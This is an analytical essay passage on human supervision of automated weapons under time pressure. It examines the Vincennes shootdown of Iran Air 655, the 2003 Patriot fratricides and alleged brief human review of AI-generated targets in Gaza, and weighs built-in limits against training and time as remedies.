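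In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) argues that an interface gives an operator control only if it is easy to use and the operator has trained on it. If a weapon continues to learn after delivery, the operator's understanding can go out of date, so the training has to continue too. Puscas is also cautious about displays that explain an AI system's reasoning, because they add complexity. An explanation helps only if the operator has time to read it before having to act.

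Designers can also change when people see a machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think first, or showing the advice only on request. But the participants in their own experiments had already committed to an answer, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first also takes time. An experiment cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* found that people under time pressure responded faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision.

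### Who must act when there is too little time

If a trained, attentive person could not have prevented the harm in the time available, it is unfair to blame the supervisor for reacting too slowly. But supervisors sometimes shorten that time themselves. The Philadelphia driver had little time to react largely because she had chosen to drink and to speed. A commander who switches on a weapon knowing that its operator will have three seconds to stop a mistake has made a similar choice, and bears more of the responsibility than the operator does.

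Advocates of restricting the system can use the same calculation to set a speed limit. Suppose stopped vehicles may come into view only 60 metres ahead. With the braking assumed earlier, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop from 45 mph. One who takes 2.7 seconds can stop only from 35 mph, and one who takes five seconds can stop only from 23 mph. A developer that plans for drivers who react slowly would have to limit a motorway system to the speed of town traffic. Few people would buy it, and a car moving that slowly on a motorway would itself be a hazard.

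The best argument for more autonomy is that a supervisor may not have time to intervene. If a driver can't brake in time, the car should brake itself, as the UN rule for Level 3 cars requires. The same reasoning supports letting a ship's gun fire at incoming missiles without approval for each shot.

The argument works only if the machine is good at the task that the person is too slow to do. MCAS acted faster than the pilots could understand it, and it was wrong. Liu and Xu say that autonomous systems work faster than people can react, which makes direct supervision impossible, but also that people must make the final decision when armed forces deploy autonomous weapons. They don't resolve this conflict. Both claims can be true only if people make that decision before the attack begins, as the ICRC proposes.

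More autonomy is easier to justify for braking than for firing. A car that brakes for a shadow may cause a collision behind it, but usually it only startles its passengers, and the driver can accelerate again. Firing at an airliner cannot be undone. A long record of successful interceptions would not be enough to justify giving a gun more autonomy unless it also included encounters with aircraft that the gun should not fire at.

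## Cases of automated weapons supervised under time pressure

In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while the ship's computers were tracking the airliner correctly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Official inquiries examined both episodes in detail, but much less is public about the officers who have reviewed computer-generated targets since 2023.

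### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

*Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once and react quickly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He concluded that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones mainly for the open ocean, where long-range radar gives a crew time to think.

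Eighteen civilian air routes crossed the Persian Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable water. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and flew towards *Vincennes* while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the crew turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other one pointing at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the control room.

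Aegis recorded what its radar detected, so investigators could compare the data with the crew's reports.

| | Aegis data at firing | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, which any aircraft may send | Mode II, which only military aircraft send |
| Type of aircraft | None, as Aegis could not identify types | F-14 fighter |

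The mistake about the signal probably began when an operator left a marker on his display over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. To read an aircraft's identification signal, he had to place the marker over the aircraft and keep moving it by hand as the aircraft flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so he may have picked up a military aircraft parked at the airfield. He announced an F-14. A colleague interrogated the aircraft again and received only Mode III, but it remained labeled an F-14. Another officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

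Fogarty could not fully explain the mistake about altitude. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, which appeared only on a small readout at each console. The readout showed 11,230 feet when the airliner was 16 nautical miles away and 12,370 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away. To see that the aircraft was climbing, someone had to remember the first figure for nearly 40 seconds and compare it with the second. A petty officer called out, with growing urgency, that it was descending. He may have been reading out the falling distance, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Several of the crew remembered a figure of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

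The radar had detected the aircraft about seven minutes before Rogers decided to fire. He knew of it as a possible threat for 3 minutes 40 seconds, but spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but chose to wait. Once the aircraft came within about ten nautical miles, he had less than a minute to decide. His crew sent repeated radio warnings, and when nobody answered, he launched two missiles.

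Flight 655's failure to answer the warnings was weak evidence that it was hostile. Its pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and probably was not listening to the emergency frequency. Some warnings were sent on a military frequency to an "Iranian F-14", and the others did not clearly identify the aircraft. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had turned as an American warship directed and nearly collided with another airliner.

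The captain of USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He noticed that it would not pass close to his ship and was not emitting radar signals, and he knew that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His judgement was right, but it was also easier to make, because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not fighting gunboats.

### Who or what the investigators blamed

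Fogarty found that no one in the Navy had been negligent. He attributed the errors to stress, fixation on one task and lack of time, and held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. General George Crist, the regional commander, censured the officer who had passed the reports of descent to Rogers without looking at the readout in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the officer's conduct was not culpable, and the defense secretary had the censure withdrawn. Crist believed that the last false report of a descent, the best-known error in the case, may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

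When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators rather than on Aegis. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But he also recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the identification marker follow the aircraft. These design changes are hard to reconcile with a finding that only the people had failed.

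*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, traces the problem to the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. By his account, RCA would send the Navy a software requirements document, and the Navy would discuss it in a single meeting of a few hours. Congress's auditors, who had been examining the Navy's tests of Aegis before the shootdown, found that crews could often work out the direction, timing and type of a mock attack in advance.

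Jaffe was recalling a dispute he had lost, but Fogarty's and Crowe's recommendations support him on the altitude display. A better display would have helped less with the mistaken F-14 label, which the crew kept for about four minutes although Aegis had recorded no military signal from the aircraft.

*Machine Failing* also describes a theory about track numbers, the labels Aegis gives to aircraft. Flight 655 was briefly track 4474 before it became 4131. The computer may then have given 4474 to an American aircraft descending to land on a carrier, so anyone who called up the old number would have seen that aircraft's data. The official timeline offers some support. About two minutes before the launch, one operator called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew reported. The match may be a coincidence, given that the crew's altitude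 figure came from after the missile hit. If the theory is right, Aegis displayed accurate data about the wrong aircraft and did not alert the crew that the number had been reassigned.

### How Patriot came to fire automatically

Patriot is a mobile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its operators must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode but can only veto shots in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army came to depend on automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s.

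Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a mistaken launch would have been a small loss in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly aircraft. Early studies found that its software handled ambiguous cases too unreliably for that setting, and when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to control each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army came out of the war confident in the system, and later cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers.

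Hawley warned against this course in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not follow up on the warning. Twelve years later, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq.

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was used to stop ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but it had no general role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights during the 30-day campaign. It called Patriot's displays, software and procedures "a poor match" to those conditions. Crews had learned to trust the software, which makes sense under heavy missile attack but made less sense in Iraq, where nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

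### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a nearby Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew interrogated it electronically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, within their rules of engagement, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

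The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of the British board of inquiry, which spread the blame widely:

- **The software:** Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
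- **The crew's training:** Instructors had taught the crew to react fast and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, with little on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms.
- **The battery's isolation:** Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only by radio through another battery, and had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes.
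- **The aircraft:** The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that set off no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without it, but the crew had no way of knowing that they needed to follow it.

If the Patriot crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known that, and they believed a missile was getting closer with each second they waited.

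This case comes closest to a weapon operating outside the conditions it was designed for, but there had been earlier signs of the problem. The Defense Science Board noted that the electronic identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to Hawley, operational tests before the war had produced some of the same kinds of incident.

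### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

About ten days later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together could interfere with one another and produce such false tracks. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a newer type that finds its target with its own radar in the last stage of flight. With no ballistic missile there, it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

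The commanders had added a human decision without changing what the machine would do afterwards. The same switch was now used both to prepare and to fire, and an officer under pressure had to remember which applied. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not destroyed the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight an officer who had done what the Army trained him to do. His objection seems right, since the board expected the officer to recognise within moments that a missile on his screen was not there.

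### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded first by barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request it, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

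The Army later added more pre-launch checks and taught crews to question the system's classification of a target. The Defense Science Board had asked for operators to have more control, which required new software and displays as well as new training. By 2017, in Hawley's judgement, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong but had done much less to build crews' expertise. Training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He also doubts that any amount of training can make people reliable at monitoring a system that almost never needs intervention.

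### Computer-generated targets since 2023

The Israeli military has used software to help find targets in Gaza. The evidence about how long officers spend checking its suggestions comes mostly from anonymous sources, so it is much weaker than the evidence about *Vincennes* or Patriot.

In late 2023 the Israeli military said that a system known as the Gospel produced recommendations quickly, and that the aim was for each one to match an identification made by a person. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a second system, Lavender, which the officers said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said their superiors had accepted the system knowing that it was wrong in about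 10 per cent of cases. The Guardian also published the officers' accounts.

The military denied this, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In November 2024 a UN special committee criticised Israel for what it described as AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. Israel does not cooperate with the committee, which therefore had no access to the military's records. The 20-second review remains an allegation, though several people made broadly consistent claims. Computer logs of when an officer opened and approved each name could show whether it is true.

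If the officers' account is accurate, their time pressure differed from Rogers's. He had only minutes because an aircraft was approaching at over six nautical miles a minute. Nothing comparable forces an officer to approve a name on a list in 20 seconds. One person would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names at that rate, and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. A military can make time for the longer reviews by assigning more staff or approving fewer strikes, so a short review would be the commanders' choice.

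### Which remedy would have worked

The table gives a judgement on each case. The row on Gaza assumes that the officers' account is true.

| Case | Built-in limit | Training or more time | Possible without automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 | Doubtful | Training to check reports against the console | Yes |
| Tornado | Narrower criteria would probably have prevented it | A short delay would probably have prevented it | Less likely, as the software supplied the wrong label |
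| F/A-18 | A separate confirmation for each shot might have prevented it | Clearer orders and better knowledge of the mode | No, not in this form |
| Gaza | A minimum review time, if officers used it to check | More time and independent evidence | Yes, but more slowly |

No simple limit would have protected Flight 655 without also protecting attackers. A speed threshold could not have separated the airliner, flying at 385 knots, from Iranian F-14s, which patrolled at 350 to 400. Fogarty suggested treating aircraft above 25,000 feet as harmless, but this flight was only going to 14,000. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft would have saved it, but any attacker could then have avoided being fired on by climbing. Limits set in advance also fail when a friendly aircraft fits them, as Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* about the automatic guns that defend ships. For example, the Tornado's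 crew died because their aircraft fitted Patriot's criteria for a missile.

More time would have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait, because the evidence was about to change, but it is less clear that Rogers would have benefited. His crew had four minutes to question the F-14 label, and nobody changed their mind after the one check that contradicted it. They needed someone whose job was to doubt the label, but the officer best placed to do so was also relaying radio reports.

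Crews have made similar mistakes with far less automation. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot followed a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, saw its lights, and shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. In 2003, automation added a confident classification that the crew had learned to trust and, in the F/A-18 case, a launch that nobody had meant to order.

### Successes, and what the records leave out

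The same Patriot force that killed three friendly airmen also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the missiles caused no deaths or damage. This was not the hardest possible test, because the missiles were slower than some other ballistic missiles and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had.

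Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft, a terrible rate, but the rate looks far lower when measured against the system's opportunities for error. If each of about 60 batteries had one chance to misjudge each of the 41,000 flights, there were nearly 2.5 million chances, and two shootdowns come to less than one per million. Not every battery could detect every flight, so the true number of chances was smaller, but the Board also put it in the millions.

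The Navy had also lost sailors when a crew held fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire in its own defence. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains need not wait for an enemy to shoot first, and Fogarty listed the memory of *Stark* among the influences on Rogers. Crews can still fire on the wrong target or fail to fire when attacked. From late 2023 American warships in the Red Sea shot down many missiles and drones launched from Yemen, some with very little warning. In December 2024 one of those ships, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18, whose crew ejected and survived.

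Inquiries follow disasters, so the public record contains few cases in which a supervisor caught an error. The official report on Flight 655 has one sentence about another American warship warning off an Iranian F-14 the day before. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot crews nearly hitting friendly aircraft in 1991. Nobody seems to have published a study of how those crews avoided doing so, although it would be at least as useful as another account of a failure.

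Published inquiries are incomplete. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Fogarty's published report omits most of the rules of engagement, and Aegis did not keep retrievable records of what Rogers and his two closest advisers did at their consoles. The British inquiry into the Tornado took more than a year to appear. The Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* attributes the delay partly to investigators' difficulty in getting American technical data in a usable format. Inquiries can also overlook developers entirely. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the official report on Flight 655 and none to RCA, which developed Aegis. It suggests that military officers, who usually staff such inquiries, are reluctant to implicate the senior officials who bought the system.
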